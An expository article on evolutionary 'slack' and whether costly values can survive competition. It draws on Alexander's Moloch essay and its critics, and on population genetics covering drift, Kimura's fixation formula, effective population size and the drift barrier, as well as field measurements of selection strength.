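# Slack in competitive selection: why values can survive imperfect competition

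## The argument that competition erodes values, and what slack means

In the theory of competitive selection, slack is how much a trait or value can reduce fitness and still persist over a stated period. The idea matters because of an argument that long competition erodes values. People care about many things that do little to help them win, such as music, or kindness to strangers who will never repay it. If those who give such things up gain even a slight edge, their successors should in time make up nearly the whole population, and the music and kindness should disappear. How far this argument holds depends on how much slack there is in real competition.

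The argument uses concepts from biology. Selection is change in a population that occurs because some heritable or copied variants leave more successors than others. The population can consist of animals, but also of firms, states or customs, because imitators copy a firm's methods and children adopt their parents' customs. A variant's fitness is the expected rate at which it leaves successors, relative to its rivals. Biologists express a difference in fitness as a selection coefficient, s, the variant's proportional advantage or disadvantage per generation. With s = −0.01, a variant leaves on average one per cent fewer successors each generation than its rivals. Because fitness is an expected rate, a variant can spread by chance for several generations without being fitter. Biologists call this kind of chance change drift.

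Competition is harder to define. In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith did not give a strict definition but listed some of its features: scarcity, a search over rival strategies, and victories that increase the winner's power to win again. A contest decided by luck alone does not count. Carlsmith's example is the card game War, which involves no skill, so its players cannot be ranked.

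A terminal value is something wanted for its own sake, while an instrumental value, such as money, power or survival, is wanted as a means to something else. The same conduct can serve either kind. For example, an employer might treat staff well out of concern for them or because contented staff work harder. According to the erosion argument, competition threatens the concern, but it threatens the good treatment only where that treatment costs more than it brings in.

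### Alexander's argument and its premises

The best-known version of this argument is Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), published on his blog Slate Star Codex. Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice whom Allen Ginsberg used as a symbol of modern civilisation in his poem *Howl*. Alexander used the name for the incentives that keep people in arrangements they all dislike, and he gave fourteen examples, including arms races and scientific publishing.

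In the example closest to biology, the first rats to reach an island find more food than they can eat and spend their spare hours on art. They breed until the island can feed no more of them, and from then on some of each generation must die. One sect gives up art to forage instead. It loses slightly fewer members each generation than the artists do, and eventually no artists remain. Any sect that tries to revive art dies out too. Alexander told a similar story about a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay better wages but would lose the business to cheaper rivals. He generalized that where competitors can trade away some value to do better at whatever the competition rewards, those who make the trade prosper and the rest disappear. Everybody ends up with about the same relative standing as before but less of what they cared about, and the process repeats until nothing is left to trade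 away.

Alexander wrote a meditation rather than a proof, and he granted that evolution in the wild is less harsh than life on his island. For the conclusion to follow in full, six things have to be true:

1. Agents differ in what they will sacrifice. Some rats will give up art for food and others will not.
2. Successors or imitators copy those differences. Young foragers grow up to be foragers.
3. Sacrifice brings a net advantage, after every hidden cost of living without the thing sacrificed.
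4. Selection outweighs noise and keeps pace with change. Luck does not swamp the advantage, and conditions do not shift before it has had time to work.
5. Nobody can stop the contest or stand outside it. The rats have no enforceable treaty and no second island.
6. The contest lasts long enough for the advantage to add up.

The manufacturer's case shows why copying belongs on the list. A ruthless owner who bankrupts a kind one changes the industry permanently only if an heir, a new branch or an imitator carries on the ruthlessness. The requirement of a *net* advantage matters more than it first seems to, because a rat that never rests may forage badly, and a workforce on starvation wages may quit or steal. Critics seldom need to refute any premise outright, since each can hold to a degree. If luck sometimes outweighs the advantage, or the contest pauses every few years, values still erode,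 but more slowly.

### How fast a costly value declines

Suppose that all six premises hold, and that some members of a population keep a value costing them c per generation while their rivals keep nothing that costs anything. Let the rivals' numbers grow by a factor of e^r each generation. The holders' numbers then grow by e^(r − c). Divide one by the other and r drops out: the ratio of holders to rivals, which gamblers would call the odds, shrinks by a factor of e^(−c) every generation. After T generations,

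odds after T generations = starting odds × e^(−cT)

A value's share of the population is its odds divided by one plus its odds. A value that begins with half the population has odds of 1. With a disadvantage of 1% per generation, its odds after 100 generations are e^(−1), or about 0.37, so its share is about 27%. The table gives the remaining share for several disadvantages and periods, always starting from a half.

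| Cost per generation | After 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 0.005% | effectively none |
| 0.1% | 47.5% | 27% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 49.8% | 47.5% | 27% |

How far a value declines depends only on its competitive disadvantage multiplied by time, so a value with a tenth of the disadvantage lasts ten times as long. With human generations of 25 years, the share in the 0.1% row falls to 27% after 25,000 years, which is far longer than recorded history. Small disadvantages also add up, so a way of life made of many such values can be at a large disadvantage overall. Someone who keeps ten values at 0.1% each has a disadvantage of about 1% against a rival who has dropped all ten.

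Because r drops out, general prosperity raises everybody's growth without changing the odds. If the ruthless leave 1% more successors, the gentler members' share shrinks exactly as fast in a rich population as in a poor one.

The rule also lets us define slack exactly, as the disadvantage per generation below which a value persists. Suppose a value starts with half the population and persists as long as its share stays above 1%. Falling from half to 1% divides its odds by 99, and the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the value persists for T generations if its disadvantage is below about 4.6/T. The slack is therefore 4.6% per generation over 100 generations, 0.46% over 1,000, and 0.046% over 10,000. Starting with 99% of the population instead of half only doubles the slack.

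Stated this way, the erosion argument is that slack tends to zero as the period lengthens, which it does when all six premises hold. If one of them fails, slack is larger than 4.6/T, sometimes by an amount we can calculate. For instance, if the contest runs in only one generation out of ten, slack is ten times as large.

### Slack and its neighbours

The word has other meanings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who popularised it among Alexander's readers, defined slack as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour, which leaves room for error, long-term plans and doing the decent thing. *Another look at slack*, which summarises a longer article in a philosophy journal, raises a puzzle about that wording, since it is hard to say what a non-binding constraint would be. Management researchers use the word in an older sense. *Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* describes a cushion of spare resources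 that keeps an organisation from collapsing under a surge of work, an idea that goes back to Richard Cyert and James March in 1963. Alexander used the word in a 2020 essay on how a period of relaxed competition can help a population find better solutions.

These senses describe what one person or organisation has at a given moment, whereas evolutionary slack is how much fitness a kind of agent can give up and still persist over many generations. The two can differ. A firm with a cash reserve has slack in the managers' sense. If the reserve carries it through a crisis that ruins leaner rivals, the reserve does not lower the firm's fitness and needs no evolutionary slack to survive.

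Economic surplus also differs from slack. Surplus is what someone gains from an exchange beyond the minimum they would have accepted. Suppose one very profitable firm reinvests all its profits and another spends a twentieth of them on public gardens. Both have plenty of surplus, but the second grows more slowly, and if new firms copy whichever is larger, garden-building declines despite the wealth. Poor farmers in a valley that no rival can reach have hardly any surplus but a great deal of slack.

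Slack can exist alongside competition. Without competition, a value could survive however much it disadvantaged its holders, as long as it didn't kill them. A value that disadvantages its holders can still survive fierce competition if the disadvantage is small, the period is short, or the outcome depends partly on luck.

The most troublesome distinction is between the erosion of values and a race that every party would like to end. Carlsmith complained, fairly, that Alexander's essay does not separate the two well enough. One of Alexander's examples has a thousand fish farms around a lake, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if nobody filters, pollution wipes out all the profits. A filter costs $300 a month. If everybody filters, each farmer earns $700, but a single farmer who disconnects the filter earns $999, and soon the others follow. The farmers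 have the same values at the end as at the beginning, and all of them would sign a treaty if somebody could enforce it. Carlsmith calls such cases negative-sum dynamics and thinks they are the easier problem, because no party wants the bad outcome.

The foraging rats are in a different situation, because a rat that never cared for art loses nothing when art disappears and has no reason to sign a treaty protecting it. Carlsmith's extreme case is agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible, and who would regard the end state as success. Better bargaining can end a race, but it may do little to protect a value that competitors do not share. Several of Alexander's fourteen examples (arms races, the fish farms, the auction in which bidders pay more than a dollar for a dollar) are races that bargaining could end, so they are weak evidence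 that values erode.

### Why so much has survived

Alexander acknowledged that many things exist that his argument seems to rule out, and he gave four reasons. The first is excess resources. A population with more than it can yet consume gets a temporary break from competition. Second, physical limits can make cruelty inefficient. For example, he argued that slave owners who treated people horribly got less work out of them. Third, competitors often compete to supply what people want, as when firms court customers and politicians court voters. The fourth reason is coordination, by agreement or by force.

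He trusted only coordination to last and thought technology would weaken the other three reasons. For example, a coffee plantation might discover a pesticide that raises yields but slowly poisons its customers, who know nothing about it. Selling coffee would then depend less closely on satisfying coffee drinkers, and the growers who used the pesticide would win. The argument from excess resources looks even weaker given the arithmetic above, because abundance slows the change in odds only where people stop turning wealth into successors. They do seem to have stopped in rich countries, where fertility has fallen below two children per woman, as *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long critique on the blog Nintil, points out.

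In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz thought that Alexander had the emphasis backwards. He compared each of the fourteen examples with ordinary facts. Kingdoms do not reliably expand until they break. Foragers never quite died out. Local governments pass rules that businesses dislike, and most communities get most people to do their share. The sequel, *Perfect Competition*, argues that competition must be imperfect, because perfect competition would destroy everything except what wins, and much of value remains.

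Perfect competition is a textbook model that requires many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full knowledge, a single price, no transport costs and no restrictions on trade. Under these conditions, price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. If any condition fails, price can stay above that level, and Mowshowitz noted that even farmers' markets, often used to illustrate the model, fall well short of it. Even when every condition holds, only *economic* profit falls to zero, which means that owners earn no more than their money and effort would have earned elsewhere. Workers still receive wages and landowners still receive rent, and they can spend this income on art. The conclusion that competition eliminates art needs the further assumption that people who spend money this way leave fewer successors.

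Mowshowitz's evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. If half the population held a value that put them at a 0.1% disadvantage per generation, 47.5% would still hold it after 100 generations, so we would expect to see many such values in the early stages of erosion too. His stronger argument is that people who put everything into competing stop raising children, repairing defences and upholding norms, so their order collapses when a new threat arrives. If that is right, total sacrifice brings an advantage for a while but a disadvantage over the longer run, and the premise that it brings a net advantage fails. Mowshowitz wrote that such shocks might cease in a static and technologically mature future, and that the danger to values would then be much greater.

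*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* challenges the analogy with evolution. Evolution works by blind trial and error over long periods, whereas people in markets look ahead, learn from strangers and change course within a year. They also deal with the same partners repeatedly, which rewards cooperation, and rivals sometimes merge, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did in 2000. These points are true, and they count against the premise that nobody can stop the competition. But learning quickly can also erode values, because a firm can copy a rival's ruthlessness as readily as its good ideas.

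The economist Robin Hanson objected that Alexander had no proof, theoretical or empirical, that competition will force our descendants to give up everything they value. Hanson argued that competition has governed life on Earth for about four billion years, and that most creatures with brains have had lives worth living. The e^(−cT) rule supplies some of the missing theory, but only if its six premises hold, which the rule does not establish. Hanson's historical evidence doesn't show that values survive competition either, because he accepted that evolution kept creatures content partly by changing what they wanted. He predicted that further competition would produce descendants who value reproduction directly. This is close to what Alexander feared, and the two differ mostly over whether it would be a catastrophe.

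Hanson also asked at what level of generality people want values to last. Suppose that our descendants communicate by text and lose most of their interest in sound, but still love other forms of art. Art would then have lasted even though music had nearly disappeared. Anyone estimating slack therefore has to specify whether the estimate is for music or for art. The broader value will usually have more slack, because its holders can switch to a form of it that puts them at less of a competitive disadvantage.

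## Chance and population size: when selection cannot see a cost

The e^(−cT) rule describes an average, and only populations large enough for chance effects to cancel out follow it closely. In smaller populations, chance can decide the outcome when a cost is small. The fourth premise of the erosion argument, that selection outweighs noise, then fails. Population geneticists have worked out how small the cost has to be.

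### Drift as sampling

Suppose Alexander's island holds ten rats, five artists and five foragers, and that making art puts a rat at no disadvantage. Ten young rats replace them, each copying the habits of an adult picked at random. The number of artists in the new generation behaves like the number of heads in ten coin tosses, which is exactly five only about a quarter of the time. If there are six, each rat in the following generation has a 60% chance of copying an artist, and nothing pulls the share of artists back towards a half. The share wanders until it reaches zero or one, then stays there because no adults with the other habit are left to copy. Geneticists say that a variant has *fixed* when the whole population carries it.

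Chance changes the artists' share more slowly in larger populations. If half the rats are artists, their share typically shifts by 16 percentage points per generation in a population of ten, but by only half a point in a population of 10,000.

The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out what happens when selection and drift act together. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, gave the chance u that a single new copy of a gene eventually fixes:

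u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

Here N is the number of reproducing individuals, and s is the selection coefficient of each copy, positive for an advantage and negative for a disadvantage. The formula applies to diploid organisms, which carry two copies of each gene, so the population has 2N copies and the new variant starts as one of them. As s approaches zero, u approaches 1/(2N), because every copy then has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of all later ones. The table gives the formula's results for N = 10,000.

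| Selection coefficient s | Chance of fixing | Compared with a neutral variant |
|---|---|---|
| +0.001 | 0.2% | 40 times |
| +0.0001 | 0.02% | 4 times |
| 0 | 0.005% | the same |
| −0.00001 | 0.004% | 81% |
| −0.0001 | 0.0004% | 7% |
| −0.001 | about 1 in 10^20 | practically nil |

Even a variant with an advantage of 0.001 fails 998 times in 1,000, nearly always because its few early carriers happen to leave no successors. Among the disadvantageous variants, one does almost as well as a neutral variant, while another with a hundred times the disadvantage has no realistic chance of succeeding.

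The smallest cost that selection can reliably act on depends on the population size, N, and can be estimated roughly. Take a variant with cost s that half the population carries. Selection changes its share by about s/4 each generation, always in the same direction. Drift typically changes it by √(1/(8N)), which is much more, but in a random direction each time, so its total effect grows only with the square root of time. Selection therefore overtakes drift after about 2/(Ns²) generations. For N = 10,000 and a cost of 0.001, that takes 200 generations. With a cost of 0.00001 it takes two million, and drift fixes or eliminates the variant long before then. *Frail Hypotheses in Evolutionary Biology* gives the classical average for a neutral variant that goes on to fix as 4N generations, or 40,000 here. Setting 2/(Ns²) equal to 4N gives s ≈ 0.7/N. Selection thus has almost no influence on costs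 well below 1/N and nearly always decides the outcome for costs well above it. For habits that each learner copies from a single model, the threshold changes by no more than a factor of two.

### Why the effective size falls below the head count

Kimura's N is the size of an idealised population in which all adults have equal chances of leaving offspring and the total never changes. Real populations of the same size usually drift faster. To apply the rule to them, geneticists replace N with the effective population size, Ne, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one.

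Ne falls below N mainly because some individuals leave many more offspring than others; an unequal number of males and females usually matters much less (Waples, 2024, *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*). In a stable population where each individual leaves two offspring on average, Ne is roughly 4N/(2 + V), where V is the variance in the number of offspring. If parents differ only by luck, V is about 2 and Ne equals N. If a few parents produce most of the young and V rises to 38, Ne is a tenth of N.

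Brief population crashes also greatly increase drift, because all later generations descend from the few survivors. A population that numbers 10,000 for nine generations and 100 for the tenth drifts about as fast as one with a constant size of 900.

A common rule of thumb puts Ne at a tenth of the head count, which *Framework for assessing genetic variation in livestock* describes as the approximate average across a wide range of species. The same work cites a median ratio of only 0.03 for more than 500 livestock breeds. These ratios are rough. Palstra and Fraser (2012) reviewed 2,617 published estimates of Ne in *Effective/census population size ratio estimation* and found attempts to relate Ne to the number of adults for only 508 of them, of which only 160 did so correctly.

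### Nearly neutral variants and the drift barrier

Kimura later proposed the neutral theory of molecular evolution, which holds that most genetic differences between species are neutral variants that fixed by drift. In this theory, new mutations are mostly either neutral or harmful enough for selection to remove. Tomoko Ohta, also a Japanese geneticist, argued in 1973 that many mutations lie in between. Her nearly neutral theory describes these mutations as slightly harmful, with selection coefficients near 1/Ne, so their fate depends on both population size and how harmful they are. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* gives rough limits for this middle range: selection determines a mutation's fate when Ne times s is far above 10, and drift does when it is far below 1.

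Ohta's theory predicts that small populations should accumulate slightly harmful changes that large ones get rid of. Endosymbionts, bacteria that live inside the cells of other organisms, are useful for testing this because they tend to have small effective populations. The same study found that radical replacements, in which a chemically different amino acid replaces the original one in a protein, had increased across their whole genomes.

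The biologist Michael Lynch turned Ohta's idea into a general limit on how far selection can improve an organism, called the drift barrier. His main example is the mutation rate. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should favour ever more accurate copying of DNA. But each improvement leaves fewer errors to prevent, so the next one brings a smaller advantage. Lynch (2012) placed the barrier at the point where that advantage drops below 1/(2Ne). Accuracy then stops rising, because random changes to the copying machinery damage it more often than they improve it.

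*Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate* (Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2026) calculates the advantage of a gene that lowers the mutation rate by multiplying the number of harmful mutations it prevents per generation, the harm each would do, and the number of generations each would have stayed with the gene. Suppose the gene prevents 0.005 mutations per generation and each would have reduced fitness by 7%. In a sexual species, the shuffling of genes separates a typical mutation from the gene within about two generations, so the advantage is only about 0.00065, and selection can promote the gene effectively only if the effective population size (Ne) exceeds about 760. In an asexual species the two never separate, so the advantage is 0.005 and an Ne of 100 is enough.

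This difference matters for values too. Ten values that each reduce fitness by a tenth of 1/Ne may fall below the threshold if people copy them separately, but their combined effect reaches it if people copy them as a package.

### Evidence from mutation rates and genomes

Mutation rates differ enormously between species, broadly in the way Lynch predicted. Lafond and colleagues give 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per DNA position per generation for humans and 7.6 × 10⁻¹² for the single-celled *Tetrahymena thermophila*, about 1,600 times lower. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2012) found that rates fall as Ne rises and also as the amount of protein-coding DNA rises. A genome with more coding DNA has more places where a mutation can do harm, so preventing mutations brings a larger advantage. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree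 of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) found a similar inverse relationship for insertions and deletions of DNA in 14 species. With more data, *The divergence of mutation rates and spectra across the Tree of Life* (Lynch, Ali and colleagues, 2023) reported the inverse relationship within every major group of organisms.

Species with small populations also tend to be large and slow to breed, so a correlation of this kind may not be due to population size itself. Lafond and colleagues describe a comparison of 55 vertebrate species in which Bergeron and colleagues (2023) found the predicted relationship, even after allowing for shared ancestry. Weinstein and Roy (2026) then took account of the animals' life histories. In their best-fitting model, generation time influenced both Ne and the mutation rate, and Ne had no independent effect. De Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026) write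 in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?* that the drift barrier fits the large contrast between single-celled organisms and vertebrates, but that it is less clear whether it explains the differences among vertebrates, whose effective population sizes vary much less.

Another difficulty is that in Liu and Zhang (2021), *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, some laboratory lines evolved lower mutation rates than their ancestor, and deleting a single gene cut the rate by 42%. If such large improvements are easy to reach, selection in the wild should already have made them, unless greater accuracy takes more time and energy. The mutation rate would then be a compromise between accuracy and those demands, rather than the point where selection becomes too weak to overcome chance. *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects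 Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* reports that a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* with a reduced mutation rate also grew to lower numbers in crowded conditions. This is a partial answer, since it suggests that a gene that looks like a pure improvement in the laboratory may be a disadvantage overall.

The evidence from genome size has held up less well. Many genomes contain long stretches of DNA with no known use, and in 2003 Lynch and John Conery suggested that this extra DNA is slightly harmful and builds up where drift is strong. They compared about 30 kinds of organism and found that Ne multiplied by the mutation rate explained 66% of the variation in genome size, according to *Did Genetic Drift Drive Increases in Genome Complexity?* (Whitney and Garland, 2010). But related species inherit both their genomes and their ways of life from common ancestors, so they are not independent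 cases. When Whitney and Garland accounted for this, they found little support for the relationship. Lynch criticised their method, and Whitney, Boussau and colleagues defended the result with further analyses in *Drift and Genome Complexity Revisited* (2011).

Some studies within single lineages have since found the pattern that Lynch and Conery expected, but other studies have not. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* (2026) separated Ne from the mutation rate and found no significant link between Ne and genome size after correcting for ancestry. These disputes are about whether differences in Ne explain particular differences between species, not about Kimura's mathematics. Differences in Ne probably do not explain differences in genome size, at least as a general rule.

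### Noise that large populations do not escape

If drift were the only source of chance, chance would create practically no slack in a large enough population. The American geneticist John Gillespie described another source, which he called genetic draft. A highly advantageous mutation arises in one individual, on a chromosome that already carries many other variants. As the mutation spreads, nearby variants on the chromosome spread with it, whatever their own effects on fitness, and the alternatives to them disappear. A variant that reduces fitness by 0.001 will spread quickly if it is right next to a new mutation that increases fitness by 0.02. Chance determines which variants are near the mutation, and a larger population doesn't remove this effect, because it produces advantageous mutations more often.

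One sign of this process is that fruit flies have less genetic variety in chromosome regions where genes are seldom shuffled, as *Molecular Population Genetics* explains. Neutral variants in those regions stay tied to their neighbours for longer. Draft in effect lowers Ne, so it further weakens selection against slightly harmful variants, as *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* points out. A population of a trillion digital agents would have hardly any ordinary drift, but draft could be strong if its members copied successful agents whole.

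Biologists have not settled how much genetic draft matters in nature. The fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* has a population of more than 10^14, according to *Previously unmeasured genetic diversity explains part of Lewontin's paradox*. Under neutral theory, two random copies of its DNA should differ at more than 10% of positions, but they differ at about 1%. Biologists call this mismatch between abundance and diversity Lewontin's paradox, after the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Roberts (2015), in *Lewontin's Paradox Resolved?*, reported on work suggesting that selection erases more of the surrounding variation in larger populations. But Buffalo (2021), in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, compared 172 kinds of animal and concluded that existing models of selection on linked genes could not account for the paradox. *Half a Century of Controversy* lists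 several other candidate explanations, including repeated population crashes.

Changing conditions also create noise that does not average out in a large population, since a bad year affects all the carriers of a variant at once. Kimura's 1962 paper covers this case. Suppose a variant's advantage averages 0.1% but varies from one generation to the next with a standard deviation of 10%. If 1% of a very large population carries the variant, it has about a 3% chance of taking over, whereas with a steady advantage of 0.1% it would be almost certain to. An established way of life can therefore have a small average disadvantage and still survive about 97% of such challenges.

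### What drift does for values

When people copy a value from one another, the effective population size (Ne) depends on how many people are copied. If a few parents, teachers or founders supply most of the copies, Ne can be tiny even in a large society, and culture can change quickly by chance. Chance also hampers ruthless newcomers, since a variant with an advantage of 0.001 usually vanishes while it is still rare, as the table showed. But that protection is temporary, because a variant that appears independently about 350 times has an even chance of taking over at least once.

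Drift does not favour good values over bad ones, and it does not preserve either. Under Kimura's general formula, a value held by half of his population of 10,000 has a 50% chance of eventually taking over if it has no effect on fitness, 45% if it lowers fitness by 0.00001, 12% if it lowers fitness by 0.0001, and about two in a billion if it lowers fitness by 0.001. Selection therefore does not systematically remove the values that lower fitness least, but even the neutral value has a 50% chance of disappearing. A neutral value that starts with a single new copy disappears 99.995% of the time.

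Timescales further limit how much drift helps. Under the e^(−cT) rule, slack over T generations is 4.6/T, so drift's threshold of about 1/Ne exceeds it only after about 4.6Ne generations. With 25-year generations, that is more than a million years for an Ne of 10,000 and 11,500 years for an Ne of 100. But drift alone takes about 2.8Ne generations on average to eliminate one side of an evenly divided population, so chance will usually have spread a value to everyone or eliminated it before drift could add to its slack.

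## How strong selection is when measured in the wild

Chance protects a trait only if its disadvantage is very small, so the amount of slack depends heavily on how large such disadvantages usually are in nature. Biologists have measured selection in hundreds of wild populations, mostly by recording the traits of individual animals or plants and then tracking which ones survive, mate or reproduce. Taken at face value, their results imply that selection could visibly change a species within a few dozen generations. Yet most species change little over far longer periods. If that is because selection is weak, disadvantageous traits have plenty of slack. If selection is strong but keeps cancelling out, a trait has slack only when its own disadvantages cancel out too.

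### Gradients, heritability and the breeder's equation

Suppose a biologist measures the beaks of 100 finches and counts each bird's offspring. Dividing each count by the average gives relative fitness, w, which averages one. The selection gradient, β, is the slope of the straight line that best fits relative fitness against beak depth, z:

β = Cov(w, z) / Var(z)

When beak depth is measured in standard deviations, a gradient of 0.16 means that a bird one standard deviation above average leaves about 16% more offspring than the average bird. But deep-beaked birds may also be bigger, and a simple slope for beak depth would then include the advantages of size. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed in 1983 how to separate the two effects with multiple regression, which in effect compares birds of the same size. The method can only account for traits that researchers have measured.

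A gradient says nothing about whether the successful birds' offspring resemble them. That depends on heritability, h², the share of the variation in a trait that comes from the kind of genetic differences parents reliably pass on. The breeder's equation combines the two. With R as the change in the population's average per generation, in standard deviations,

R = h² × β

With a selection gradient of 0.16 and a heritability of 0.3, a trait's average shifts by about 0.05 standard deviations per generation (R = 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048). If both numbers stay constant, it shifts by one standard deviation in about 20 generations.

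### What the surveys found

The gradient of 0.16 in this example is the median from the best-known survey of the field. In *The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations*, Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues (2001) collected more than 2,500 estimates from 63 studies of 62 species, published between 1984 and 1997. They compared the sizes of the gradients, ignoring their signs. Small gradients far outnumbered large ones, and the researchers concluded that strong directional selection, which pushes a trait up or down, was uncommon. More than 80% of the estimates were for body size and shape and very few were for behaviour, so the survey is only indirect evidence about selection on anything resembling a value.

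Hereford, Hansen and Houle (2004), in *Comparing Strengths of Directional Selection*, objected that nobody had defined what counts as strong selection. They proposed measuring traits relative to their mean instead of their standard deviation, so that the selection gradient gives the proportional change in fitness for a proportional change in the trait. Fitness itself has a gradient of one on this scale, which provides a benchmark. Only 38 studies reported enough information for the conversion. Among estimates that controlled for other traits, the median was 0.54, meaning that doubling a typical trait would raise fitness by 54%. After they corrected for one source of bias, the median fell to 0.31, which they still considered very strong selection.

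The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because the gradient per standard deviation equals the mean-based gradient multiplied by the trait's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). If beaks average 10 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, a mean-based gradient of 0.54 becomes only 0.054 per standard deviation. The mean-based figure is larger because it describes the effect of doubling the beak, and no finch has a beak twice the average size. Kingsolver, Diamond and colleagues later pointed out in a review, *Synthetic analyses of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (2012), that the largest mean-based gradients come from traits that vary little. They saw no biological reason for selection to be strongest on those traits and thought the large values misleading.

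Even 0.16 per standard deviation is not small. Hereford and colleagues noted that most populations of modest size span at least four standard deviations, so individuals at the two extremes would differ by 0.64 in relative fitness. By comparison, the largest disadvantage in the earlier table of declining values was 1%.

Selection also does not seem to be weaker in small populations. The meta-analysis *Are heritability and selection related to population size in nature?* found no relationship between population size and the strength of selection on traits.

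### Why the estimates are probably too high

Sampling error inflates these medians. The standard error of a gradient is roughly the standard deviation of relative fitness divided by the square root of the sample size. With 100 finches and a standard deviation of one, it is about 0.1. If beak depth had no effect, studies of this size would still give gradients that differ from zero by 0.08 on average, in either direction. Ignoring the signs makes this scatter look like selection. Most studies in the 2001 survey had fewer than 135 individuals. When Hereford and colleagues subtracted the inflation expected from sampling error, the median per standard deviation in their own smaller collection fell from 0.09 to 0.06.

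Publication bias can add to the problem, since a study that finds no significant selection is less likely to be published. Kingsolver and colleagues saw some signs of this when they plotted estimates against sample size. The bias may not be severe, because most studies in the 2004 collection measured many traits or populations, so no single result would have decided whether a study was published. Biologists may also prefer to study traits they already expect to matter. Hereford and colleagues suspected this, but found no significant difference between studies that stated such an expectation and those that did not.

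A more serious weakness is that about 98% of estimates use one component of fitness, such as surviving a winter or winning a mate, to stand in for total fitness. The size of the error depends on the component. In birds, a proportional change in fecundity affects population growth only about a quarter as much as the same change in fitness would. Hereford and colleagues therefore multiplied their corrected mean-based median for fecundity, 0.23, by 0.25 and got 0.06. The same adjustment for survival still left selection at least a third as strong as selection on fitness itself.

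They did not believe that their uncorrected figures were typical of all traits. They argued that a population could hardly sustain selection that strong on even 50 traits at once, and an organism has far more than 50. Typical directional selection on a randomly chosen trait is therefore probably well below 0.16, although nobody knows by how much.

### The puzzle of stasis

At 0.048 standard deviations per generation, a trait would move 48 standard deviations in 1,000 generations, which for human height (standard deviation about 7 cm) is more than three metres. Lowering the selection gradient to 0.06 would still give a change of well over a metre. Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues (2017), in *Bigger Is Fitter?*, use the term "stasis paradox" for the mismatch between how easy it is to find selection on heritable traits and how rare clear cases of wild vertebrates evolving in response are.

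The pattern extends to much longer periods. *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts* (Uyeda et al., 2011) combined field records, fossils and comparisons between living species to track vertebrate body size. Size changed quickly over short periods, but differences between related populations stayed within fairly narrow limits for up to about a million years before they began to widen.

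Species can evolve faster than they usually do. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* lists wild populations that evolved tolerance of metals in soil, resistance to herbicides or responses to severe drought, all within 5 to 20 generations. This leaves the question of why populations in ordinary conditions do not keep evolving.

One possible explanation is that selection often changes direction, so that a dry year reverses the effect of a wet one. Adam Siepielski and colleagues examined this in 2009 using studies that had measured the same population in two or more years. Their collection, as updated in 2011, had 5,519 estimates from 89 studies, and the sign of selection seemed to change often. But sampling error can also change the sign of an estimate. If the true gradient is always 0.05 and its standard error is 0.1, the estimate will have the wrong sign in about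 31% of years.

Michael Morrissey and Jarrod Hadfield reanalysed part of the data in 2012 and attributed about 90% of the year-to-year variation to sampling error. They found that usually more than 85% of the remaining variation lay between traits rather than between years for the same trait, and they called selection "remarkably constant over time".

Siepielski co-wrote the 2012 review by Kingsolver and colleagues, which accepted half of this argument. They replied that the 85% figure compares changes over time with differences between traits, which depend partly on arbitrary choices. For example, selection for fast development is positive if a biologist records the rate of development and negative if she records the time it takes. They said that pooling many species and sites inflates the figure in the same way. They did agree that there was little evidence for frequent reversals in most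 populations, despite clear cases such as Darwin's finches. Morrissey and Hadfield seem to have been right that most of the apparent reversals were noise. But their result applies only to the periods that field studies cover, so it cannot exclude reversals over centuries.

Under two other explanations, selection can be constant but something offsets it. In a trade-off, a trait that helps in one part of life harms in another, as when bright plumage attracts both mates and hawks. Correlations between traits can also offset selection. Big animals usually develop slowly, for example, so selection against slow development may offset selection for large size. Kingsolver and Diamond (2011), in *What Limits Directional Selection?*, tested these ideas on the combined survey data. They found little sign of trade-offs between components of fitness for most traits, and correlated traits clearly reduced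 selection only on body size. These findings are weaker evidence against the two explanations than they seem, because a typical study measures between one and four traits and one part of the life cycle, and could easily miss an offsetting disadvantage elsewhere.

With environmental covariance, part of the measured selection is not real. Well-fed animals grow large and also have many young, so size and success go together even if size does nothing for success, and the offspring of large animals inherit no advantage. *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* explains that such a trait would not evolve even if it were heritable, since selection is not acting on the genes behind it. In the rodents that Bonnet and colleagues studied, heavier animals had higher fitness, so the selection gradient alone would have predicted an increase in body mass, but the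 population evolved towards lower body mass.

The environment can also make selection strong when there is little genetic variation for it to act on. Among Soay sheep, a feral breed from the Scottish islands of St Kilda, selection on birth weight is strong in harsh years, when the trait shows little genetic variation, and weaker in good years, when it shows more. In great tits, warm springs increase both selection and genetic variation, which should speed up evolution, so this mechanism is not general.

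The remaining explanation is stabilising selection, which would account simply for long stasis if most populations already sit near an optimum and selection removes extremes on both sides. Surveys do not show this pattern overall. Fitness curves that bend down on both sides of the average are about as common as curves that bend up, except for body size, where more than 65% bend down. But extreme individuals are rare, and a sample of 100 contains few of them, so failing to detect stabilising selection is only weak evidence against it.

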